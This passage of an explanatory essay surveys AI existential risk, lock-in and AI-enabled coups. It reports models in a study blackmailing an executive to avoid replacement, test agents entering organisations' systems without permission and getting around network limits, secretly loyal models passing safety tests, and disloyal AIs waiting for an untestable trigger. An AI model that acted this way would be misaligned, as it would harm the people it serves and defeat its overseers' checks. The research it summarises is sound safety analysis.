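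*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave 16 language models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. This counts against the idea that moral understanding guarantees good behaviour. But the researchers designed the scenario so that the models had few other ways to avoid replacement, and they found no evidence of such blackmail in real use.

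In the 2026 incidents, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. METR concluded that the agents in the largest case were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Anthropic's cases arose partly from human error, because the tests had been set up incorrectly.

The incidents strongly support the possibility and incentives premises, because companies had already built agents that could plan and carry out attacks on well-run organisations. They partly support the alignment premise, because the agents took harmful steps against their developers' wishes when those steps helped with a narrow task. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But gaining access to a computer system for a test is much less than gaining lasting power over people. METR's finding about motives is consistent with Thorstad's view that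 agents may pursue useful means, but not to a catastrophic degree.

The incidents are mixed evidence about high-impact failures. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and the companies investigated, published what they found and paused some of their work, which is how people hope companies will respond to warning signs. In September, however, OpenAI reported that another agent had got around its network restrictions, so the first round of fixes had not been enough. The incidents provide almost no evidence about disempowerment, because people stopped these agents and a much more capable system might be harder to stop. They also provide no evidence about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

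How much the overall probability changes depends on how much people doubted the later premises. If we treat possibility and incentives as certain and keep Carlsmith's other 2021 figures, his estimate rises from 5% to 10%. The same change to the superforecasters' figures raises their product from 0.2% to only 0.3%. Someone who always expected people to contain dangerous systems has much less reason to change their mind, unless the incidents also make containment look harder.

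### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Even if alignment were solved, AGI could still cause a catastrophe, because obedient AI systems could help a few people seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who has tried to take over a country has needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on crowds, officials can delay orders, and workers can go on strike. Plotters would no longer face these obstacles if AI systems and robots that obeyed them did these people's jobs.

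Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass its safety tests and later be deployed in the armed forces of several countries. Or a company's leaders could keep its most capable systems to themselves. They would then have the equivalent of a vast staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while everyone else used much weaker systems.

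Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. In his scenario, governments eager for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and eventually merge with the security services. They could then threaten to cut off a whole country's access to AI, much as a union threatens a national strike. He thinks elites would also have less reason to keep democratic institutions once a country's wealth and military strength no longer depended on its people. He presents all this as a tail risk, severe but unlikely.

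The main reply is that rivals would have powerful AI too. A company a month ahead of its competitors would probably struggle to overpower a state. Carvalho accepts that this part of his argument depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders. However, a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. A government also would not need to outcompete the companies within its borders if it used its legal authority to take control of them.

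Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to assist with coups, let independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. These precautions could help, especially against company insiders. They would do less to stop a head of state who could order developers to remove them.

A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the group gained lasting control of enough of the world to decide humanity's future. AI could make such rule much more durable, as the next section explains. But a dictatorship in one country, surrounded by powerful rivals, might still fall, as earlier ones have.

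A human coup and an AI takeover can reinforce each other, though people sometimes treat them as alternatives because plotters need systems that obey them. Plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons and infrastructure, hide the systems from outside experts, and remove many of the people who could have intervened. If the systems turned out to have goals of their own, they would be well placed to take power from the plotters.

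### Could people lose their influence gradually?

Humanity might lose control without a coup or any AI system disobeying its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. For example, a government that needs taxes and soldiers has to keep its population reasonably healthy and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

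In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies have a reason to produce those things. If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, much less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers wanted.

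Competition could push companies to hand over work and decisions to AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. A company that waited for human approval of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Companies could also copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers have to obey minimum-wage laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, but would have few equivalent costs for AI. And if students expected AI to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, giving employers another reason to use AI.

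Voting might not protect people, because a state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend much less on its citizens, and those companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If this led to looser rules, the companies' profits and influence would grow further. Kulveit and colleagues use this feedback to explain why people might fail to stop the process even after noticing it. The institutions that could otherwise correct each other would all become less responsive at the same time.

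People's living standards could rise or fall as a result. In a milder version, people grow richer through investments or government payments but control an ever smaller share of the economy. Nearly all activity might eventually serve purposes that mean nothing to them, such as building computers to perform calculations no human understands. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an enormous loss of potential. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford food, which could end in extinction.

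People could own the AI systems and live on the profits, or governments could tax AI and share out the money. This might keep people comfortable, but their income would depend on property rights and political decisions that they had less and less power to defend. Democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, but pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. A generous settlement therefore seems most likely to last if people secure it before they lose their bargaining power, and if elections continue to decide who governs.

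AI could also help people protect their interests. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, they might spot harmful changes sooner and organise against them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues point out that aligning individual systems would not be enough, because every company could have a perfectly obedient AI and still face pressure to replace its workers. They show that coordination would be hard, but not that it would fail. The claim that the loss would be permanent is the most speculative part of their argument.

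Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or political unrest, and either might stop companies from building more advanced systems. This could give people time to respond, but it would not remove the danger if progress resumed under the same pressures.

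AI might also replace fewer workers than these accounts suppose. Carvalho quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages without creating "a completely workless future". They assumed that AI's abilities would remain limited, which would not be true of AGI. Carvalho adds that human abilities could decline as AI improves, because people who expect to lose to machines may stop learning difficult skills. He thinks this could shrink output, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that might keep growing while serving people less and less.

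### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Published estimates of the risk differ partly because people are answering different questions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he found it encouraging that language models learn a great deal about human values from text, but noted that large companies had begun racing to release them.

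Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. This claim is conditional, not a forecast that extinction will happen by a certain date. They want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question was about the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Although different researchers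 answered the two questions, the gap suggests that the wording affected the answers considerably.

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | More than 10% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | The same | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% |
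| AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power caused by AI | 5% (median) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Near certainty |

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' low estimates, because he did not find their written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. Todd found that they have also underestimated recent AI progress. But this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, since they mainly doubted that AI systems, once built, would cause catastrophic harm.

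The estimates by Ord, Carlsmith and the superforecasters leave out the risk that people use obedient AI to seize power. They also leave out much of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seeking power. The total risk from AI is therefore higher than these estimates, though nobody has estimated the probability of the other two routes in comparable detail.

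Reviewers of Carlsmith's report have disagreed even more widely. Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would be possible, and he agreed that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Most of the gap between their estimates came from the premises about alignment difficulty, which Thorstad gave 0.1%, and disempowerment, which he gave 0.5%. Carlsmith gave each 40%.

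## Could AGI make values and institutions permanent?

No government has kept its values and institutions unchanged for more than a tiny fraction of the time humanity might last. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, soldiers change sides and foreign armies invade. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to remove nearly all of these causes of change, so an institution built with AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

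They argue that people could store a detailed specification of their values without losing any of it, and could build AI systems that would keep pursuing those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers then agreed to set up an institution built on these systems and let it defend itself, it could stop almost anyone from disrupting it. MacAskill adds another route to permanence in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He argues that whoever first divides up space may be able to keep their shares indefinitely.

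On either account, values can be locked in even if change remains possible. MacAskill points out that a ruler might be free to change his mind at any time and never do it.

### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves values better than memory does, but a text covers only the cases its writers thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, the founders of an institution could also leave behind an AI system that had discussed borderline cases with them at length and could judge cases they had never imagined. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into software, the founders could leave copies of themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think people could preserve many kinds of goal in this way, including democratic government, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion.

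Computer hardware sometimes fails, so a stored mind would gradually pick up errors without digital error correction. The simplest method of correction is to keep several copies of the data and regularly reset each bit to the value that most copies have. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With 11 copies, at least six must flip, and the chance falls below one in 2 billion. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

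The method also works for computation. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common result becomes the input to the next. For a computation with *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*. A computation of 10²⁰ steps would need only about twice as many machines per step as one of 10¹⁰ steps.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy there, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid, but the copies preserve only a record of the founders' values, and something would still have to act on that record.

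### Building institutions that stay loyal

Human institutions depend on people who have their own aims and eventually die. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An institution run by AI systems could avoid succession. But mortality may be a less important source of change than this implies. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, suggesting that most dictators lose power in other ways first.

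Rebellion is one way a regime can end, and it often succeeds because soldiers or police join it or stand aside. Loyal AI forces could help plotters seize power, and would also protect them from rebellion.

All this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a solution to a relatively easy version of it would be enough. Human-level systems would suffice, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The founders might also accept a system that shared most of their values, because a long line of human successors would probably share fewer. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue then either.

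A system that started out loyal could still change as it learned. Engineers might be able to keep its goals in a separate component that learning never altered, in which case error correction would be enough to preserve them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values might be too. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the power of any system that has been running for a long time. Before an important decision, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original system, tell them what had happened since, and ask them to rule. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

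The way someone summarised events could influence the ruling, so different copies would hear the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. For routine work, the institution would often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. For jobs that need long experience, such as scientific research, copies with less exposure to the subject would have to approve each new idea or design.

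A disloyal system might behave well only during tests. It could wait for a signal that testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could test, and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They acknowledge that resetting and testing AI systems in these ways could do great harm if the systems have moral status.

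The institution could also refuse to consider anything that might change its values. It could avoid particular arguments, stop all philosophical inquiry or, at the extreme, halt technological and social progress. A stagnant society would have little new to learn, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth. But if progress stopped too early, the civilisation might never develop the technology to leave before the Earth became uninhabitable.

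### Preventing disruption

The strongest version of the argument assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance over the world, and therefore no foreign enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

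A dominant institution could also watch its own population. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI system watch one person constantly would cost nearly $90,000 a year. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold each decade, and 20 years at that rate would reduce the annual cost to about $2,400. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival force or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

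New technology has often changed people's values, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. A dominant institution with unlimited loyal AI systems could probably keep control despite new inventions, and eventually there might be nothing important left to invent.

Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to survive such disasters much better than humans. Asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, whereas computers could run on nuclear power. To survive for more than a billion years or so, an institution would have to settle other solar systems. Each expedition could carry the original values and rules for settling later differences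 between colonies.

Finnveden and colleagues think aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable civilisation, since aliens might be more powerful. They also worry about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

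### How likely is lock-in?

These percentages concern what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that anyone will create an institution they could never change, and they allow that almost nobody may want to. They also don't claim that lock-in would become possible as soon as AGI arrived. But they think values might settle without much deliberate effort once people stopped dying of old age, major inventions ended and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

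One reason to expect lock-in is that it needs to happen only once. If every century brought a 1% chance of entering a permanent state, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 centuries would be about 0.004%. The calculation fails if societies can make the annual chance fall towards zero and keep it there. But a society that did this would have made its own openness to change permanent.

Leaders could extend their rule in stages, without planning for a million years from the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step has a 95% chance of success, the leaders would have a 36% chance of completing 20 steps, which would cover about 10 million years. The example assumes that they can keep doubling their time in power without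 taking greater risks. Surveillance, longer lives and loyal AI systems make that assumption more plausible.

Two pressures could lead rulers to take the first steps. AGI might speed up technological change and conflict so much that rulers would need unusual stability just to live out their natural lives. If medicine could keep them alive indefinitely, they would also have a selfish reason to hold on to power for far longer. They could then choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that most of the population would sincerely support their rule. MacAskill thinks this kind of dictatorship might not need surveillance.

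MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, so it is best to treat it as his personal judgement.

### Dividing up space

Values could also become permanent without a dominant world power. If it is much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one, its first owners could keep it for as long as they liked. They might sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. A "finders keepers" rule would most benefit the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. This could happen soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours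 to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a physical argument for the defenders' advantage in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between civilisations that control the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. An attacker who focused 10³⁵ watts of laser light on the Earth could tear it apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to be hit after that delay, while a civilisation that lived in billions of habitats on irregular orbits would be almost impossible to hit.

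Projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but they travel more slowly than light. If one were launched at 90% of light speed, the defenders would have more than 250,000 years to prepare after seeing the launch. They could use lasers to push it slightly off course, which would take far less energy than launching it. Invading ships would have to slow down before they arrived, which would use a lot of fuel and make them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources on the war than it would gain from the conquered galaxy, although a civilisation that hated its neighbour might attack anyway.

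Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist, and he assumes that nobody discovers a way around the known laws of physics. The advantage also depends on preparation, because an inexperienced civilisation that kept everything close to its stars could be easy to destroy. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who presents Millidge's argument, notes that humanity is in this position while it lives on one planet. He adds that if the argument is right, a land grab lasting a few million years could almost permanently determine who controls each galaxy.

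This is not enough for MacAskill's argument, which also concerns individual star systems. The defenders Millidge describes benefit from the huge distances between galaxies, and Wiblin says their advantage grows with distance. Neighbouring stars are often only a few light years apart, so an attacker's information would be years old instead of millions of years old. The owner of a whole galaxy might therefore be secure even if the owner of a single star system was not. Agreements not to attack could protect individual star systems, especially if AI systems enforced them.

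Defenders who could stop a conqueror might be unable to stop someone who only wanted to destroy. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. If 100,000 star systems governed themselves, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% in the first century and 63% within a thousand years.

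Vacuum decay would gain an attacker no territory, so nobody would cause it out of ordinary greed. Stone is more concerned about someone who wants to end suffering across a whole galaxy. Over a long enough period, even a very rare motive could matter. This is a serious objection to the idea that a patchwork of independent civilisations would last, but a weaker one to permanence in general, because Stone thinks the remedy is an extremely effective system of government, in place before anyone settles other stars. Such a system might need to be nearly as stable as the institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

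### Could values drift anyway?

Finnveden and colleagues consider loyalty the least certain part of their argument. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to avoid, but they say they cannot rule out every source. Even a very low rate of drift could matter. An institution that let through one important change every million years would be extraordinarily stable by human standards, but it would still change a million times in a trillion years.

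Experiments on current AI agents provide some early evidence. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told language models to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given records from weaker models that had drifted from the goal, the recent models often drifted too and did not return to it.

This gives some support to resetting systems, since the recent models did well without the bad records. It also reveals a weakness in cross-checking. A fresh copy needs to know what has happened since its values were recorded, and it could pick up a predecessor's mistakes from the same history it has to judge. Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that, as long as some testers remain unaffected, those few could raise the alarm and have the rest reset.

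Supervisors may also struggle to notice drift in time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as the gradual result of actions that each look plausible, which makes it hard to detect and correct as it happens. A supervisor who approved each step on its own could let an institution move far from its founders' aims. Comparing the institution's current policies with its original values might reveal the change, if the supervisor could tell drift from a sensible response to new circumstances.

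Majority voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If a thousand identical copies all found the same bad argument convincing, they would vote for it unanimously. Giving the copies different histories would help only if their mistakes then differed. We can therefore infer little from near-perfect storage about how stable a learning system's behaviour would be. These problems don't show that drift is unavoidable, because nobody designed today's agents to remain unchanged for centuries.

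### Would competition prevent lock-in?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor what people do. He sees competition between societies as the main exception, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

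The economist Robin Hanson objected to Karnofsky's argument. As Karnofsky describes the objection, competing populations of digital people would keep growing until nearly everyone had to work constantly just to survive, and no government could preserve a more comfortable way of life if its rivals would overpower it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson also disputed MacAskill's worries about value lock-in, though he agreed that the future might be very big and that this matters a lot.

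Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress and take control of the world. The major powers might divide the galaxy between them and agree not to attack each other. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack. The first two reasons depend on political events that nobody can predict with confidence, and the third on the uncertain physics of war in space.

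Even if competition continued, its outcome might be predictable. The most aggressive and hardest-working beings might spread through most of the galaxy, whatever values people had today. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three possible futures, in which governments lock in whatever they choose, competition produces this predictable result, or the outcome remains open. He thinks this could still be the most important century if all three are possible and events this century determine which one we get. The argument works only if people can influence which future happens. If competition would lead to the same result whatever people did, nobody today could affect the long-run outcome.

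Karnofsky thinks that even if lock-in were impossible, this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That would matter enormously, but the effects might not last for billions of years.

### Would everyone eventually agree?

Careful thinkers might reach similar moral conclusions wherever they started, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. If so, institutions that kept thinking about ethics would grow more alike over time, and their founders' values would matter much less. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this would make their thesis false for such institutions. It would still apply to any institution that refused to investigate questions that might change its values.

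Convergence therefore protects the future only if the people in power are willing to reflect. MacAskill thinks dictators would be less likely to reflect, because nobody could make them defend their views and they would never have to hear opposing ones. He also worries about technologies that would let people edit their own minds. A religious zealot might choose to make his faith immune to evidence, and members of a political party might come under social pressure to make their loyalty irrevocable. If such people held power for long enough, the conclusions they would have reached through further thought would not affect the future.

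Moral progress could slow even without dictators or zealots. MacAskill suggests that it may depend partly on new generations growing up without all of their parents' assumptions. If people could design their successors to share their moral views, this source of progress might disappear.

### Protecting good institutions

The methods that could make a tyranny permanent could also protect democracy and human rights. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. A free society that could never fall to a dictator would be much safer than one that had to defeat a new threat every century. Countries with different values might also design AI systems together to enforce a compromise, such as a permanent ban on weapons capable of destroying civilisation. This could allow them to cooperate even if they didn't trust each other's future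 leaders.

People might also make their mistakes permanent. The original US Constitution allowed slavery. If the framers had used AI to enforce that text forever, without amendments, they would have preserved slavery along with the separation of powers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, an AI system might stop a general from seizing power but allow voters to rewrite the constitution.

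The founders would still have to decide how easily voters could change the protected rules. If a simple majority could abolish elections, one bad vote might end democracy for good, but if almost nobody could change anything, later generations would be stuck with the founders' errors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society could first make itself secure against war and coups, then spend hundreds of years deciding which of its values, if any, to make permanent.

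## Would a future controlled by AI be a loss?

AI systems that took power from people could use the same methods to make their own values permanent. Civilisation might then continue under their control for billions of years without us, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would end it. To work out how much would be lost in a takeover, longtermists have to compare the future people would create with the one AI would create.

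Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that longtermists often don't compare a future controlled by AI with one controlled by humans. They take Bostrom's argument about what would be lost if we never settled space and apply it to AI. In Barnett's view, they confuse the loss of all future life with the replacement of humanity by another form of life. These are very different events for anyone who counts everyone's wellbeing equally.

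### How the stakes depend on what AI would do

If a future run by people is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0, the loss from an AI takeover is 100 minus the value of the future that AI would create.

| Value of the AI-run future | Loss from a takeover | Gain from cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

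Raising the assumed value of an AI-run future from 0 to 50 halves the stakes of an AI takeover. This could change which risks someone works on. At a value of 50, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of an asteroid impact that left nothing behind would do as much good as a two-point cut in takeover risk.

But half of an astronomical number is still astronomical. With the 10²⁴ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill treat as a minimum, the values of the two futures would have to match to within about one part in 100 trillion for the difference to be as small as 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive now. Nobody can estimate the value of a civilisation that precisely. The expected loss could still be close to zero if the uncertainty were balanced. For example, someone might think an AI-run future equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, compared with 100 for a human-run one. The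 expected loss from a takeover would then be zero, although an enormous amount would depend on which figure was right.

### Would misaligned AI create anything of value?

Bostrom has argued that an AI system could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values. A superintelligence with the paperclip goal could turn billions of galaxies into paperclips, and nobody would be there to benefit.

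Yudkowsky goes further in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He thinks human values have many parts, and that losing just one could make the future almost worthless. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever.

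Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that it is provincial to call a future controlled by AI a loss, because a galaxy full of creatures nothing like us could find great value in their own goals. He has nothing against a very strange civilisation, but he doubts that an AI with the wrong goals would produce one, since most possible goals give it no reason to create anyone who enjoys anything.

Yudkowsky's argument has weakened since he made it, because developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing instead of specifying their goals from scratch. The argument may also apply to humans. People disagree about morality, so if a small difference in values could ruin the future, each of us should also expect little from a future run by other people. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that people share the parts of human values that matter most, such as boredom and affection, and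 disagree mainly about how to weigh them. That seems true of most people, but it is less clear that these shared parts would be enough for a good future once someone had the power to reshape whole galaxies.

### Could AI successors flourish?

Barnett thinks it is unclear whether alignment makes the long-run future better on the total view, though he expects it to help people alive today a great deal. On the total view, it doesn't matter whose wellbeing is being counted, so a machine that enjoyed making paperclips would count for as much as a person who enjoyed owning a luxury watch. Total utilitarians might still prefer aligned AI if it were more likely than unaligned AI to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings. Barnett finds both reasons weak.

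He points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in the two lineages, it is probably not a rare accident, and training AI systems in complicated environments might produce it again. Developers would also train aligned and misaligned systems in similar ways, so there is no obvious reason why only the aligned ones would be conscious.

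Few people are total utilitarians about creating conscious beings. Barnett says that, apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as farmers do when they breed animals for meat. Many people would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of happy digital minds. He expects that people who had solved alignment would spend most of their new wealth on themselves. Their AI workers would be conscious if conscious workers were cheaper to run, and the same would be true in an economy run by AI.

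A commenter on Barnett's post explains why many people who fear AI are unmoved by his octopus comparison. They think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as things humans happen to use it for. Evolution could have produced consciousness in many animals even if achieving goals doesn't require it. These people also imagine something more like a single system pursuing a single aim, which might contain very few minds, than an AI "civilisation". The commenter doubts this picture, but Barnett's comparison works only if it is wrong, because a future with so few minds would probably have little value on the total view.

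The same commenter points out that AI systems would probably spend far more time producing things than consuming them. A machine might feel satisfied each time it finished a paperclip but still have a miserable life, if fear and stress made it work better.

In an earlier essay that Barnett responds to, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warns against confusing an AI's moral status with the quality of its goals. People might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it control of the universe. He thinks many people are optimistic because they imagine AI systems as humanity's children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its profits.

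Christiano does think some unaligned systems would be good successors, meaning he would rather give them control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than that. One candidate is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation of the Earth. It would not have our exact values, but it might have developed kindness and curiosity for similar reasons. He guessed that the value of what unaligned AI did for its own purposes would offset about 25% of what people lost by building it. He said that more thought could lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

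Barnett's best argument is that AI systems learn from human writing and so are likely to acquire goals that people would recognise. He accepts that a system could learn human concepts without caring about what humans care about, and the blackmail experiment described earlier is a reason to take this possibility seriously. His argument makes Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate look too confident, but gives little support to the idea that an AI-run future would be as good as a human one.

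### Would a human dictator do better?

In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025), who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely than parents can monitor a child.

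The relevant comparison, however, is between the kinds of AI and human that would seize power. Suppose half of all AI systems had good values and a 2% chance of taking over, and the other half had bad values and a 20% chance. If one of these systems took over, there would be a 91% chance that it had bad values. But Davidson thinks the tendency to take over may depend mainly on whether a system accepts human control, and less on its ultimate goals. If both kinds had the same chance of taking over, the fact that an AI took over would not be evidence about its values. He expects reality to fall between these two cases, so a takeover would be a moderately bad sign about the AI's values.

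A human who seized control of the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson acknowledges that such a person might behave better once nobody could threaten them and there was plenty for everyone. He also thinks an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

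Davidson's case is weakest where it relies on the behaviour of chatbots. He acknowledges that future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks, which reward them for finishing work quickly and not for being kind. Such a system could waste much of the future on things nobody values. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people on the site had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. If Davidson is right, though, it would be a mistake to make AI systems perfectly obedient without also making it harder for their owners to seize power.

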